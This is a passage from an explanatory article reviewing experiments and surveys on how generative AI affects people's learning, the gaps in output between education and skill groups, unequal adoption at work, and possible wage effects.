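The result is more encouraging than the Argentine one because the later questions were new. However, the students were assigned to learn about the topic and knew that a test would follow, while the Argentine participants were assigned to answer an email. Their instructions mentioned further questions, but nothing in the task required them to remember the report.

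The students also spent about as long on the session with AI as without it, but they wrote less and used the time to read and search for information. Contractor and Reyes suspect that the laboratory encouraged this by offering few other ways to spend the 35 minutes. In ordinary coursework, a student who saves time with AI can stop early, so Contractor and Reyes do not conclude that AI would raise learning overall. The Argentine participants could finish early, and on average those with the assistant did.

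Two other experiments that Contractor and Reyes cite also found lasting benefits. Lira and colleagues (2025) measured a 0.41 SD gain on a test of cover-letter writing 24 hours after people had practised with AI. Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) found a gain of the same size when they asked learners to modify code a week later.

### Consultants and patent lawyers

The evidence from professionals is less favourable. Wiles and colleagues studied consultants at Boston Consulting Group who took on data science problems outside their own skills. The trial involved 986 people, of whom 487 submitted work, though the abstract gives the sample as 573. The treatment group had ChatGPT with GPT-4 and 20 minutes of training in using it. The control group had 20 minutes of training in using Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and other public resources. The researchers then gave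 each consultant two of three 90-minute tasks, all designed so that ChatGPT couldn't solve them alone.

Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the control group in coding, 20 points higher in statistics and 17 points higher in prediction, on a scale that compares them with professional data scientists. When everyone then answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT, the researchers found no evidence that the treatment group did better. They compare the technology to an exoskeleton, which lets its wearer lift heavy loads but gives no extra strength once it comes off. The treated consultants had also become worse than the control group at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve.

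This result is more discouraging than the Argentine one, because the consultants should have had more chances to learn. They spent far longer on their tasks and had to contribute at several steps because ChatGPT couldn't finish the job. But they were then tested on general technical knowledge, while the Argentine participants were asked for the answer to a problem they had just worked on. Wiles and colleagues might well have found some carry-over too if they had asked consultants to explain the solution they had just submitted.

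Two 90-minute sessions may also be too short to acquire a new skill. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of 133 lawyers who write patent applications at 11 American firms. The researchers gave two thirds of the lawyers an AI drafting tool that Google had not yet released. David Autor, the economist who had suggested that AI might be "skill-democratizing", worked on the study with six Google employees. It appeared in September as NBER Working Paper 35720.

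After about 10 days, the lawyers drafted part of a patent application from notes on an imaginary invention. After about 90 days, they did this again with a harder invention. Patent attorneys at another firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI. Access to the tool raised quality by 0.34 SD the first time and 0.38 SD the second (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*).

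The lawyers then did a different exercise without AI, correcting a draft full of errors. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a summary on a Korean software forum, reports that lawyers with at least seven years in practice did 0.45 SD better on this exercise if they had spent the three months with the tool. Less experienced lawyers did no better on average, even though AI had improved their drafts more than their seniors'. Autor described AI as "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

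That phrase would fit the Argentine results well, but the evidence comes from very few junior lawyers. Only 91 people completed the exercise without AI. By Park's count, 24 of them were juniors, of whom 17 had used the tool earlier and 7 had not. A simple comparison of those two groups has a margin of error of about 0.9 SD in each direction. The juniors could have gained as much as the seniors, or lost a good deal, and the experiment would probably not have detected it. According to the registry entry, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the researchers deliberately made the treatment group twice as large as the control group, partly because of recruiting constraints and partly to win users for a Google product.

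The average may also hide two opposite effects. In Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, Autor and Rodchenko describe a split in the scores of juniors who had used AI, with more strong scores and more low ones. Some may have studied the tool's suggestions while others just accepted them. With so few people, the split could also be due to chance.

### When people did worse afterwards

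In several other experiments, people who had used AI did worse without it than people who had never had it. Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied high-school mathematics classes in Turkey in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Students with an ordinary version of GPT-4 solved more practice problems than students without it. On a later exam without AI, the students who had used GPT-4 scored 0.19 SD lower than the others, according to Contractor and Reyes. In this experiment, the comparison group practised what the exam would test, and the students with GPT-4 could skip that practice.

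Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Those who learned it with an AI assistant scored substantially worse when tested without one. Liu and colleagues (2026) also found a loss, in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Cruces and colleagues report that the harm in both studies was concentrated among people who had delegated the problem-solving to AI, and they split their own treatment group by time and help because of these findings.

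Strömberg and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary coursework, where AI raised students' homework scores but lowered their exam scores. Exam scores fell most among students who finished their homework unusually fast and got unusually high marks for it. These students resembled the quick, heavy users in Argentina.

There is also some evidence from everyday work, but it is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that an AI assistant helped customer-support agents learn. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs that endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera, had lost skill after using AI routinely.

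Losses like these are consistent with the small gain in Argentina, where nobody was practising for an exam and the follow-up tested a fact that the assistant could supply. Students in Turkey had to solve new problems, so a correct practice answer helped little unless they had worked out how to get it.

### What makes a gain last

Contractor and Reyes argue that gains last when people use AI to support their own thinking, and fade when it does the work for them. They had a language model sort the students' ChatGPT conversations. About 49 percent of the users worked with AI, mostly by asking it to explain things, and 32 percent had it do the work, mostly by drafting their essay. In the first session, students who had AI do the work wrote essays 0.54 SD better than the control group's. A week later, without AI, their advantage had shrunk to 0.02 SD. Students who had asked for explanations had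 an advantage of 0.05 SD at first and 0.22 SD a week later.

The pattern is suggestive, but the later figures are imprecise, and neither group's advantage in the second essay is significant. On the knowledge test a week later, students who worked with AI gained 0.29 SD and those who had it do the work gained 0.19 SD. With a few dozen students in each group, that difference is too small to mean much. The students also chose how to use AI, just as the Argentine participants chose how long to spend, so those who asked for explanations may have been the ones who wanted to learn.

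Experiments in which researchers decide how people use AI provide better evidence. Bastani and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4 that gave teacher-written hints instead of solutions, and the harm in their title refers to AI without such guardrails. In another experiment cited by Contractor and Reyes, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that students learned more from guided study with AI than from unguided access. In two studies, teacher-led practice with a chatbot raised test scores by 0.21 to 0.26 SD. Across 13 randomized experiments, AI improved learning by an average of 0.18 SD, and losses tended to occur where AI could do the practice for the learner.

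The Argentine assistant was closer to the kind that produces losses, because participants could ask it for the whole answer and paste that in. This was sensible for an experiment about output, but an employer who wanted staff to learn from the work would probably set up the assistant differently, perhaps by requiring users to give their own diagnosis first. The employer might then have to accept slower replies or a smaller immediate gain.

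Prior knowledge may also matter. The Middlebury students in the lowest quarter by college grades or admission-test scores gained only about 0.05 SD on the knowledge test, while those in the third quarter by admission-test score gained 0.40 SD. Among the patent lawyers, the clear gain was for the seniors. Someone who knows the field can recognize a good suggestion, see why it is good and reuse the idea, which a beginner may not be able to do. If that is right, the same assistant could narrow the gap in people's output while the gap in their skills grows. In Argentina, the less educated group had, if anything, the larger gain in the follow-up, but it only had to repeat a diagnosis that the assistant had probably already given.

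## Why other experiments find narrowing, no change or widening

Experiments have produced different results on who gains most while they have access to AI. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies that compared stronger and weaker performers in the same job. AI narrowed the gap in output in seven of them, including studies of legal work, ad copywriting and taxi driving, and widened it in the other three, which covered investment analysis, small businesses and student debating. A British experiment that isn't on the list compared people by education, as the Argentine one did, and the more and less educated groups gained about equally.

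### Early studies within one occupation

The idea that AI helps weaker performers catch up rests largely on four studies from the first years of generative AI. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026) summarizes all four, as do Cruces and colleagues. None of the four studies used "less skilled" to mean less educated.

| Study | Participants | AI | Meaning of "less skilled" | Result |
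|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 444 college-educated professionals | ChatGPT, before the release of GPT-4 | A low grade on a first writing task | Quality rose by 0.45 SD on average, and by more for the less skilled |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | 5,172 customer-support agents | An assistant built on an early GPT model | Little experience or weak past results | Agents resolved about 15% more issues per hour; novices gained 30 to 35%, the most experienced very little |
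| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group | GPT-4 | A low score on a first consulting task | Quality rose by 43% in the lower half and 17% in the upper half |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 software developers at three companies | GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type | Little experience or a junior post | Developers completed 26% more tasks, with larger gains for the less experienced |

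Three of the studies assigned AI at random. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond instead used differences in when a company gave agents its assistant.

The consultants' percentages somewhat overstate how much the lower half caught up, because they measure each half's improvement against its own earlier score. If the lower half had started at 4 out of 10 and the upper half at 6, gains of 43 and 17 percent would be 1.7 and 1.0 points. Some people also score in the lower half through bad luck, and they tend to do better the next time with or without AI.

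We can learn little about education from these results. In a call centre, a graduate in their first month counts as less skilled than a colleague with a high-school diploma and five years' experience. An AI assistant that helps the graduate catch up narrows the productivity gap between new and experienced workers, but it could widen the gap between more and less educated ones.

Something similar may have happened with computers. Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025), in *Equalizer or amplifier?*, cite evidence that computers increased inequality across education levels while reducing it across levels of cognitive ability.

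### Whether there is a gap to close

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023), in *No Great Equalizer*, ran the experiment most like the Argentine one. In July 2023 they gave 1,041 working-age adults in Britain three short exercises. They encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT, and told the other 537 not to.

In the first exercise, participants improved a harsh, badly spelled email about a workplace dispute. They then assessed how persuasive two opposing texts on universal basic income were and finally answered three questions about a difficult passage from a law-school admission test. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. ChatGPT raised grades by 0.61 SD on the email, 0.41 SD on the assessment and 0.92 SD on the comprehension questions.

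People with a university degree scored higher on all three exercises, but the difference was significant only for comprehension. ChatGPT raised the grades of people with and without degrees by about the same amount, so the education gap changed little.

Cruces and colleagues, who cite a 2025 version of the study, say that performance without AI did not differ by education. If so, the obvious explanation for the different results is that the British participants had no education gap for AI to close. The Argentine team had made sure that its task produced a gap, whereas many people can rewrite a rude email well whatever their schooling.

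That explanation fits the email and the assessment, but not comprehension. In the 2023 draft, graduates had a significant lead in comprehension, and it remained even though ChatGPT helped a great deal. AI can narrow an education gap only in tasks that have one, but evidently it doesn't do so in all of them.

The British experiment could also have missed a modest narrowing. With about 1,000 people split by education and by access to ChatGPT, the standard error of a change in the gap would be at least 0.12 SD, by a rough calculation that is not in the paper. If graduates led by 0.2 SD and ChatGPT closed three quarters of that gap, the change would be 0.15 SD, which an experiment of this size would usually miss. The British experiment would probably have detected a narrowing of 0.408 SD, the size found in Argentina.

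The sample may have mattered too. The polling company YouGov recruited only people who said they already had a ChatGPT account, about 16 percent of those it asked in spring 2023. People without a degree who had signed up that early were probably unusual, and perhaps closer to graduates in their ability to do these tasks. The YouGov participants also used their own accounts, while the Argentine participants got a tutorial and an assistant with the report already loaded.

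The clearest gap in Britain was by age. Without ChatGPT, people aged 35 or under did little or no better than those over 50, but with it they led by 0.3 to 0.7 points on the five-point scale. The change in the gap was significant at the 5 percent level for comprehension and at the 10 percent level for the email. The Argentine experiment could not have found this because nobody in it was over 45.

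### How much of the task AI can do

When AI can do a whole task, people who submit its work should get similar grades whatever their own abilities. That fits the Argentine experiment and Noy and Zhang's, since in both most people with access to AI submitted its text unchanged.

Student debaters can't delegate as much to AI. It may supply arguments, but they still have to deliver them and answer the other side. In Antonio Roldán-Monés's study of a university debating competition, participants with higher ability gained more from AI. Cruces and colleagues read this as a sign that people differ in how much they can benefit from it.

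The British exercises support the explanation only in part. Haslberger and colleagues thought that ChatGPT was most useful for complex tasks with a clear answer and less useful for ambiguous ones, where people also found it harder to explain what they wanted. ChatGPT helped least on the ambiguous exercise, which involved judging how persuasive two texts were. It also made grades on that exercise more unequal, raising the standard deviation from 36 to 42 percent of the average grade. On the comprehension exercise, where the answers were in the text, the standard deviation fell from 50 to 46 percent of the average.

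But comprehension is also the exercise where graduates kept their lead. Grades on it varied a great deal even with ChatGPT, which means many participants did not submit the same good answer. Some may have ignored ChatGPT, and others may have asked it poor questions or received wrong answers. AI's ability to do most of the task may not matter much if people don't let it, or if its answers are unreliable.

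Results from software development are even less consistent. Less experienced developers gained more in Cui and colleagues' experiments, and Imas describes a similar result at Ant Group, a Chinese financial company, where senior staff showed no significant gain. In a 2024 Google experiment, however, AI cut time per task by 21 percent, and more experienced developers gained more. Daniotti and colleagues (2026) studied over 160,000 developers and found gains concentrated among experienced developers, with little evidence that those early in their careers benefited.

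The results may differ partly because AI took over different amounts of the work. An early coding assistant could finish a line or write a short function, which would save a beginner a search through the manual but save an expert only a little typing. When AI writes larger pieces of a program, more of the remaining work is deciding what to ask for and checking that the result fits with the rest of the program, and experience should help with both.

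The methods also differ. In Daniotti and colleagues' study, which was not an experiment, developers decided for themselves when to use AI. Experienced developers may have picked better moments to use it, or worked on projects that suited it. Output is also hard to measure in software development. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, the share of software builds that succeeded fell by 5.5 percentage points, so some of the extra activity may have been trial and error.

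### Whether the user has to judge the advice

AI sometimes gives bad advice, and people who follow it can end up worse off than if they had received no advice. In an experiment, Otis and colleagues gave 640 small business owners in Kenya either a GPT-4 business assistant, which they could consult through WhatsApp, or a standard business guide. After five months, the assistant had made no significant difference to average revenue or profit. But businesses that were doing well at the start improved by roughly 15 percent, while those that were doing badly got 8 to 10 percent worse.

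The same advice could help one shopkeeper and hurt another. Suppose an assistant gives both the same ten suggestions. Six would each raise monthly profit by $10, and four would each lower it by $20. A shopkeeper who follows all ten loses $20 a month. One who recognizes and rejects three of the bad ones but follows the rest gains $40.

The Kenyan owners also had to decide what to ask, then carry out the advice with their own money and time. Established businesses may have had more cash to try a good idea, so the result doesn't prove that judgement made the difference. But the weaker businesses' losses are hard to explain if their owners could tell which advice to ignore.

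Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a similar danger among consultants. They set some tasks that GPT-4 handled well and one that it tended to get wrong. On that one, consultants with GPT-4 did 19 percentage points worse than those without it, apparently because they trusted a confidently worded but wrong answer. Similar consultants using the same model had done much better on the other tasks.

In the Argentine experiment, participants had little need to check the assistant's answers, because pasting one in usually earned a good grade. If the assistant had often wrongly blamed the delivery platform for the slow burgers, participants who could read the table themselves would have had a much larger advantage.

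More educated people aren't necessarily better at judging AI's output. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, studied 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineers. The students spent at least three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how large language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except large language models. In an exam afterwards, the ChatGPT group averaged 56 percent and the other group 48 percent.

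Students' skill at using AI significantly predicted how much they gained from ChatGPT, but their college grades and prior knowledge of the subject did not. Anand and Idan define this skill as the ability to write clear requests, check the answers and follow up on them. Beginners benefited most if they had this skill, and much less if they lacked it.

This result warrants caution, partly because the exam tested what students had learned rather than the work they could do with AI. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, compared with nine in the group with it. How the researchers measured skill at using AI is also unclear, since they list it among the students' self-ratings in one place and say in another that they inferred it from behaviour. Because the subject was language models, students skilled at using ChatGPT may also have had an advantage on the exam.

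Anand and Idan also gave some beginners a plan of which topics to study and in what order. These students averaged 45 percent, compared with 38 percent for beginners who had only ChatGPT, and their scores were less spread out. The plan seemed to help students most if they had little skill at using AI, though both findings are significant only at the 10 percent level. The tutorial in Argentina may have had a similar effect.

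Less skilled workers sometimes gain more from AI even when they have to judge its advice. Customer-support agents could accept or reject each of the assistant's suggestions, and novices gained most, while the work of the best agents sometimes got slightly worse. The assistant had learned from past conversations, so novices probably learned things from its suggestions that good agents already knew. A reader who commented on Lichtinger's article described another experiment, in which low performers improved with AI and high performers got worse. The reader suggested that people who already know something about a problem can struggle to absorb a lot more information.

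Of the three explanations, the need to judge advice best explains the cases in which AI made people worse off. The large gains among weaker performers are better explained by how much of the task AI can do. But the studies also differ in country, outcome, duration and other ways, and the explanations were mostly proposed after the results were known. A proper test would give similar people the same task and change one feature at a time, such as how often the AI is wrong.

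### How better AI can narrow a gap and then widen it

Benzell and Myers offer a more general explanation. A job consists of several tasks, and a worker may be better at some than at others. In their simplest version there are two tasks, and a worker's output is:

output = √(skill at task 1 × skill at task 2)

The formula multiplies the skills, so each adds more when the other is high. For example, a good analysis has little value if nobody acts on it.

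Now suppose an AI tool can do task 1. Workers use it if it is better at the task than they are, and otherwise do the task themselves:

output = √(the higher of the worker's and the AI's skill at task 1 × the worker's skill at task 2)

Elena and Marcos are two invented workers whose job is to analyse reports and then persuade colleagues to act on them. Elena has a skill of 9 at analysis and 4 at persuasion, so her output is √(9 × 4) = 6. Marcos has a skill of 4 at analysis and 1 at persuasion, so his output is √(4 × 1) = 2. The AI can analyse but can't persuade.

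| AI's skill at analysis | Elena's output | Marcos's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or less | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 6.25 | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 25 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Until the AI's skill passes 4, neither has a reason to use it. Between 4 and 9, only Marcos uses it, so his output rises while Elena's stays the same, and the gap narrows. Above 9, Elena uses it too. Their analysis is then equally good, and each further improvement in the AI raises Elena's output more because she is better at persuasion. When the AI's skill reaches 16, the gap is the same size as it was without AI, and above 16 it is larger.

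An experiment run when the AI's skill was 8 would correctly find that AI reduced inequality between Elena and Marcos, but a better AI would not reduce it further. In the abstract of the 2026 NBER version, Benzell and Myers report that inequality falls and then rises in many of the cases they study.

The reversal depends on how we measure the gap. Without AI, Elena produces three times as much as Marcos. Once both use AI, she produces twice as much, however good the AI becomes. The gap in Argentina is a difference in fixed units, like the last column of the table, so it could widen again.

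The outcome also changes if AI can do both tasks. Suppose its skill is 16 at analysis and 2.25 at persuasion. Marcos would use it for both and produce √(16 × 2.25) = 6, while Elena would still do the persuading herself and produce 8, leaving a gap of 2. If the AI's skill at persuasion rose to 4, they would both produce 8. Benzell and Myers conclude that workers' output converges fastest when AI improves at all of a job's tasks, though any task it can't do will leave some inequality.

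Elena is better than Marcos at both tasks, which is common for mental work. Among 1,618 Americans, Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between math and verbal scores on the SAT, a college admission test, and it was positive in every industry and occupation. Other researchers estimate the correlation between mental and manual skills at about −0.4 to 0.1, so people who are good at one are often no better than average, or even worse, at the other.

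In a job that combines reading technical drawings with skilled manual work, one worker might have a skill of 9 at reading drawings and 1 at manual work, and produce 3. Another might have a skill of 1 at reading drawings and 4 at manual work, and produce 2. An AI with a skill of 4 at reading drawings would raise the second worker's output to 4, above the first worker's 3. But a machine with a skill of 4 at manual work would raise the first worker's output to 6 and leave the second worker's at 2. Whether a tool narrows a gap depends on which task it does and which workers are bad at that task.

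Results from inside firms may also not hold for the population because of how firms hire. If a company hires people of similar overall ability, those who are weaker at one task must be stronger at another. Benzell and Myers show that if workers are perfectly sorted by overall ability, skills are negatively correlated within each firm even when they are positively correlated among workers in general. In that extreme case, everyone in a firm would have the same output and there would be no gap to study. Real firms sort people less neatly, and most studies inside them have found narrowing.

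The Kenyan losses don't fit the model because it assumes that workers always know whether the AI is better than they are, so access never reduces their output. It also assumes that everyone is equally good at using AI. Benzell and Myers acknowledge both limits and say their predictions would be less clear-cut if people with weaker skills in other areas tended to be better at using AI.

The model also holds jobs fixed and leaves out wages. In *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) let workers move between tasks and also find that improvements in AI tools need not push inequality steadily in one direction. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) model the whole labour market, including wages, retraining and moves between occupations.

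### After GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. Cruces and colleagues say their result is specific to one generation of AI and could weaken or reverse as AI improves.

The Argentine result seems to fit the case in which AI can do both tasks better than the early stage of the example with Elena and Marcos, in which only the weaker worker uses AI. GPT-4.1 could find the cause of the problem and write the email, so participants only had to open the chat, pass on the boss's questions and decide what to submit. The more educated participants also used the assistant and gained a good deal from it.

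If so, a stronger model would probably change the gap very little on this task. It would raise both groups' scores, but it wouldn't help people who ignored the assistant, and they may account for most of the remaining gap. The gap would shrink further if more people used the assistant, or if the software read the boss's email and drafted a reply automatically.

In other work, as AI takes over longer and harder tasks, people may increasingly be left to choose the right problem, notice a plausible mistake in a long analysis, and get others to cooperate. If more educated people are better at these things, the gap in what people produce with AI could widen again, because a stronger model would make that advantage more valuable. If the human part depends more on practical knowledge, such as knowing which grill cook has the patience to train a newcomer, the gap could close or reverse.

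There is little evidence on which is more likely. The consultants and the Kenyan business owners both used GPT-4, but AI helped the weaker consultants more than the stronger ones and harmed the weaker business owners. The kind of work must therefore matter as well as the model's capability. *The Economist* observed in June 2025 that newer studies, which looked at more complex tasks, more often found larger gains for high performers. But both the tasks and the models had changed, so we can't infer from this what better models would do on the same tasks.

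Merali's experiment with 13 models comes closer to a direct test because it varied the model and kept the tasks the same. On self-contained tasks, people did about equally well whichever model they had. They don't automatically carry the benefits of a better model into their work, so some may do so more than others.

Anthropic's survey of 81,000 Claude users also offers some hints about the effects of recent models. The American Enterprise Institute's article *Who Benefits from AI?* reports that the largest gains in the survey were at both ends of the wage distribution. Low-wage workers often said that AI let them take on tasks they couldn't do before. However, these gains are self-reported, and the survey covers only people who chose to use Claude.

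No experiment from the second half of 2026 seems to have compared education groups while they were using AI. The simplest way to find out how the gap is changing would be to repeat the Argentine experiment with a third group that gets a current model. Adding a task in which the report leaves out something important would show whether the gap widens when people have to notice information the AI lacks.

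## From task scores to wages and inequality

AI could narrow the performance gap between more and less educated workers without narrowing the pay gap. Cruces and colleagues make no prediction about wages. They write that the effects on the labour market depend on who adopts AI, how employers divide up tasks, what governments do and how wages adjust, which they consider "beyond the scope" of their study.

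Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, explains pay differences between education groups by the supply of educated workers, the demand for them, and institutions such as unions and minimum wages. The experiment measured none of these. It also reported results in standard deviations (SD), which have no fixed monetary value. An email that scores one SD higher might save an important contract or make no difference to the business.

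### When access is unequal

In the experiment, about half of each education group got the AI assistant. At work, more educated people are more likely to have one, and Cruces and colleagues warn that unequal adoption can "attenuate or reverse" the narrowing they found. Their estimates make it possible to calculate how unequal adoption would have to be to have that effect.

Let *h* be the share of the higher-education group with access to the assistant, and *l* the share of the lower-education group. Access raises their average scores by 0.834 and 1.242 SD, so:

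education gap = 0.548 + 0.834 × h − 1.242 × l

If 70 percent of the higher-education group and 40 percent of the lower-education group have access, the gap is:

0.548 + 0.834 × 0.70 − 1.242 × 0.40 ≈ 0.635 SD

The gap is then about 0.63 SD, wider than the 0.548 SD without AI, even though less educated people who get the assistant gain more from it than more educated people who do. Both groups still improve on average, by 0.58 SD in the higher-education group and 0.50 SD in the lower-education group.

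AI narrows the gap only if 1.242 × l is larger than 0.834 × h, which means:

l / h > 0.834 / 1.242 ≈ 0.67

So the lower-education group's access rate has to be at least about 67 percent of the higher-education group's. If 70 percent of the more educated have the assistant, at least 47 percent of the less educated need it. This calculation is not in the paper. The break-even ratio is uncertain because both effects used to calculate it are uncertain, and its rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from 51 to 84 percent.

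The formula also makes the strong assumptions that everyone does work like the Argentine task and that people who have AI gain as much from it as the average participant did, with the same tutorial and preloaded report. But people tend to get AI where it is most useful to them, so the gains among those who have it could be larger than average in either group.

### Use of AI at work, by education

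Three American surveys report how use of AI at work varies with education. *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's research blog, gives the share of workers who had used it in the 12 months before November 2025. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,275 workers surveyed in the summer of 2026 and counts those who used it at least once a month. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) uses survey data collected until March 2026, but its breakdown by education dates from December 2024.

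The last column of the table puts each survey's rates into the formula, as if using AI were the same as having access to it.

| Survey | More educated | Less educated | Ratio | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty Street Economics | 58.7% (college degree) | 22.9% (no college degree) | 0.39 | 0.75 SD |
| Lazer and colleagues | 74% (graduate degree) | 30% (high school) | 0.41 | 0.79 SD |
| Hartley and colleagues | 37% (college degree) | about 20% (high school or some college) | 0.54 | 0.61 SD |

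All three ratios are below the break-even point of 0.67, and the two more recent ones are also below the lower end of its confidence interval. The implied gaps would be even wider with the effects of use. The first row is closer to the Argentine groups, because the second compares people near the two ends of the education scale. For AI to start narrowing the gap in the first row, 39 percent of workers without a degree would have to use it, rather than 23 percent.

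AI use was much more equal among the Argentine participants. Before the experiment, 68 percent of the lower-education group and 77 percent of the higher-education group had used AI, a ratio of 0.88. But these figures include occasional users, and the study admitted only people who could use a computer for the task.

The American figures probably exaggerate the problem, because people with different schooling do different jobs. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 14,000 workers between August 2025 and May 2026 and found that 85 percent of information security analysts used AI for their work, compared with 14 percent of janitors and building cleaners. Cleaners rarely write reports, so a cleaner who doesn't use AI isn't falling behind at writing them. The formula should use rates of AI use among people who do the same task.

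Bick and colleagues come close to providing these. They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and, if they used AI, which of these tasks it regularly helped with. The task explained 11.2 percent of the variation in whether people used AI for it. Adding education, age, sex and race raised this only to 12.7 percent, while adding a separate term for each individual raised it to 44 percent. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a St. Louis Fed summary of the paper, they conclude that demographic characteristics explain little about who uses AI among people doing similar tasks.

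That conclusion is correct, but AI use could still differ enough between education groups to matter here. The reported distribution suggests that workers used AI for about 20 percent of their tasks. Suppose half the people doing a task were graduates, and 25 percent of them used AI for it, compared with 15 percent of the others. Education would then explain only about 1.6 percent of the variation in AI use, because most people in both groups would still not be using it. That is about as much as all four demographic characteristics explain together. Yet non-graduates would be using AI only 60 percent as often as graduates, which is below the break-even point. Age and sex presumably account for some of what the four characteristics explain, so the true difference between education groups is probably smaller than in this example and could fall on either side of the break-even point.

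Office jobs that often don't require a degree are a particular concern because they involve a lot of reading and writing. Bick and colleagues compared actual AI use with the use they would expect from ratings of what AI can do. They expected 61 percent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants to use AI, but 17 percent did. They expected the same share of customer service representatives to use it, and 30 percent did. The researchers suggest that these workers may have weaker technical skills or less incentive to use AI, or that rules about confidential data may limit their use. Some occupation figures rest on few respondents (the minimum was 20), but the pattern holds for several clerical jobs.

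Unequal adoption may also be temporary. Adoption among more educated workers can't exceed 100 percent, so less educated workers can catch up as AI spreads. If the rates rose to 90 and 70 percent, for example, the formula would give a gap of 0.43 SD. AI could therefore widen the gap in its first years and narrow it later, even if the technology and each person's gain from using it stayed the same.

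### Why some workers go without

Some workers can't choose whether to use AI at work. In the Liberty Street Economics survey, 37 percent of employees said their workplace didn't offer AI tools, and another 11 percent said their employer prohibited their use. Only 16 percent had an employer that offered AI training, although 38 percent considered it important.

Workers without a degree were among those with the least access to training, and they valued it more than graduates did. The researchers asked people without training how much of their salary they would give up for an identical job that offered it. The average was 11.4 percent, but 61 percent would give up nothing. The question was hypothetical, and actual job-seekers might give up less.

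Employers' attitudes seem to matter even where AI is available. *Discussion of Mind the Gap* (Sadun, 2025) comments on a comparison in which 43 percent of American workers used generative AI for their job, compared with an average of 32 percent in six European countries. Differences in workers, occupations, industries and firm size accounted for 55 percent of this gap, and whether employers encouraged AI use accounted for 80 percent of the rest. Employers may encourage AI most where staff are already keen to use it, so encouragement may not have caused all of that difference.

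Some employees may avoid AI because of what others would think. Cruces and colleagues mention workplace norms as a possible source of unequal adoption, citing 2025 studies by Bursztyn and colleagues and by Almog. Someone who expects a manager to see AI use as cheating or a sign of incompetence may prefer to work without it. The experiment largely removed this worry by telling participants that they could paste in the assistant's text and that only the answer would count.

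Participants in the experiment had a tutorial, a chat window on the same page, and permission to use the assistant. Under these conditions, the less educated were nearly as likely to use it as the more educated (a ratio of 0.94). Real workplaces have more obstacles to using AI. People who have learned to use AI for one task also tend to go on to use it for others. Bick and colleagues found that workers who had been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users with similar jobs. An early lead in AI use could therefore grow for a while.

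Even among workers who use AI, the more educated may be more likely to benefit. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, 59 percent of workers with a graduate degree said AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 20 percent of high-school graduates. Dividing these figures by the shares who used AI suggests that about 80 percent of users with a graduate degree saved that much time, against 67 percent of users with a high-school diploma. This pattern is closer to the Argentine results for speed, where the more educated gained slightly more, than to the results for quality. However, people often misjudge how long something would have taken without help, and the survey's online panel was not a random sample.

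### When more people can do the job

Even with equal access, pay depends on how many people can do a job as well as on how well they do it. In their 2025 paper *Expertise*, David Autor and Neil Thompson treat expertise as both a source of productivity and a barrier to entry, as Lichtinger explains. When few people have a skill, they face less competition, which keeps their pay up. If AI supplies part of the skill, more people can compete for the work.

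Automation can raise or lower pay in an occupation. When it removes the easy parts of a job, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay tends to rise. Removing the hard parts lets more people qualify, which tends to lower pay. Autor and Thompson found both patterns in four decades of American data.

A hypothetical town shows how this could affect the pay gap between education groups. In the town, 100 people with degrees write business reports for $2,000 a month, and 300 people without degrees work in shops for $1,000 a month. Each additional report writer lowers report writers' pay by $6, because employers need another one less. Each person who leaves the shops raises shop workers' pay by $4, because shops must compete for those who remain. An AI assistant then makes report writers more productive, so employers are willing to pay each of the 100 an extra $300.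 The assistant may also enable some shop workers to write reports.

| | Report writers' pay | Shop workers' pay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| With AI, nobody can switch | $2,300 | $1,000 | $1,300 |
| With AI, 50 shop workers switch | $2,000 | $1,200 | $800 |
| With AI, anyone can switch | $1,520 | $1,520 | $0 |

If nobody can switch, the pay gap widens. This could happen even if shop workers with the assistant wrote reports as well as graduates, as long as employers still required a degree. In the last row, 130 people leave the shops, and pay becomes equal. The original report writers then earn $480 less than before, although AI has made them more productive. Shop workers who never use the assistant earn $520 more. The higher-education group's gain of 0.834 SD in Argentina therefore doesn't imply that its members would earn more once everyone had AI.

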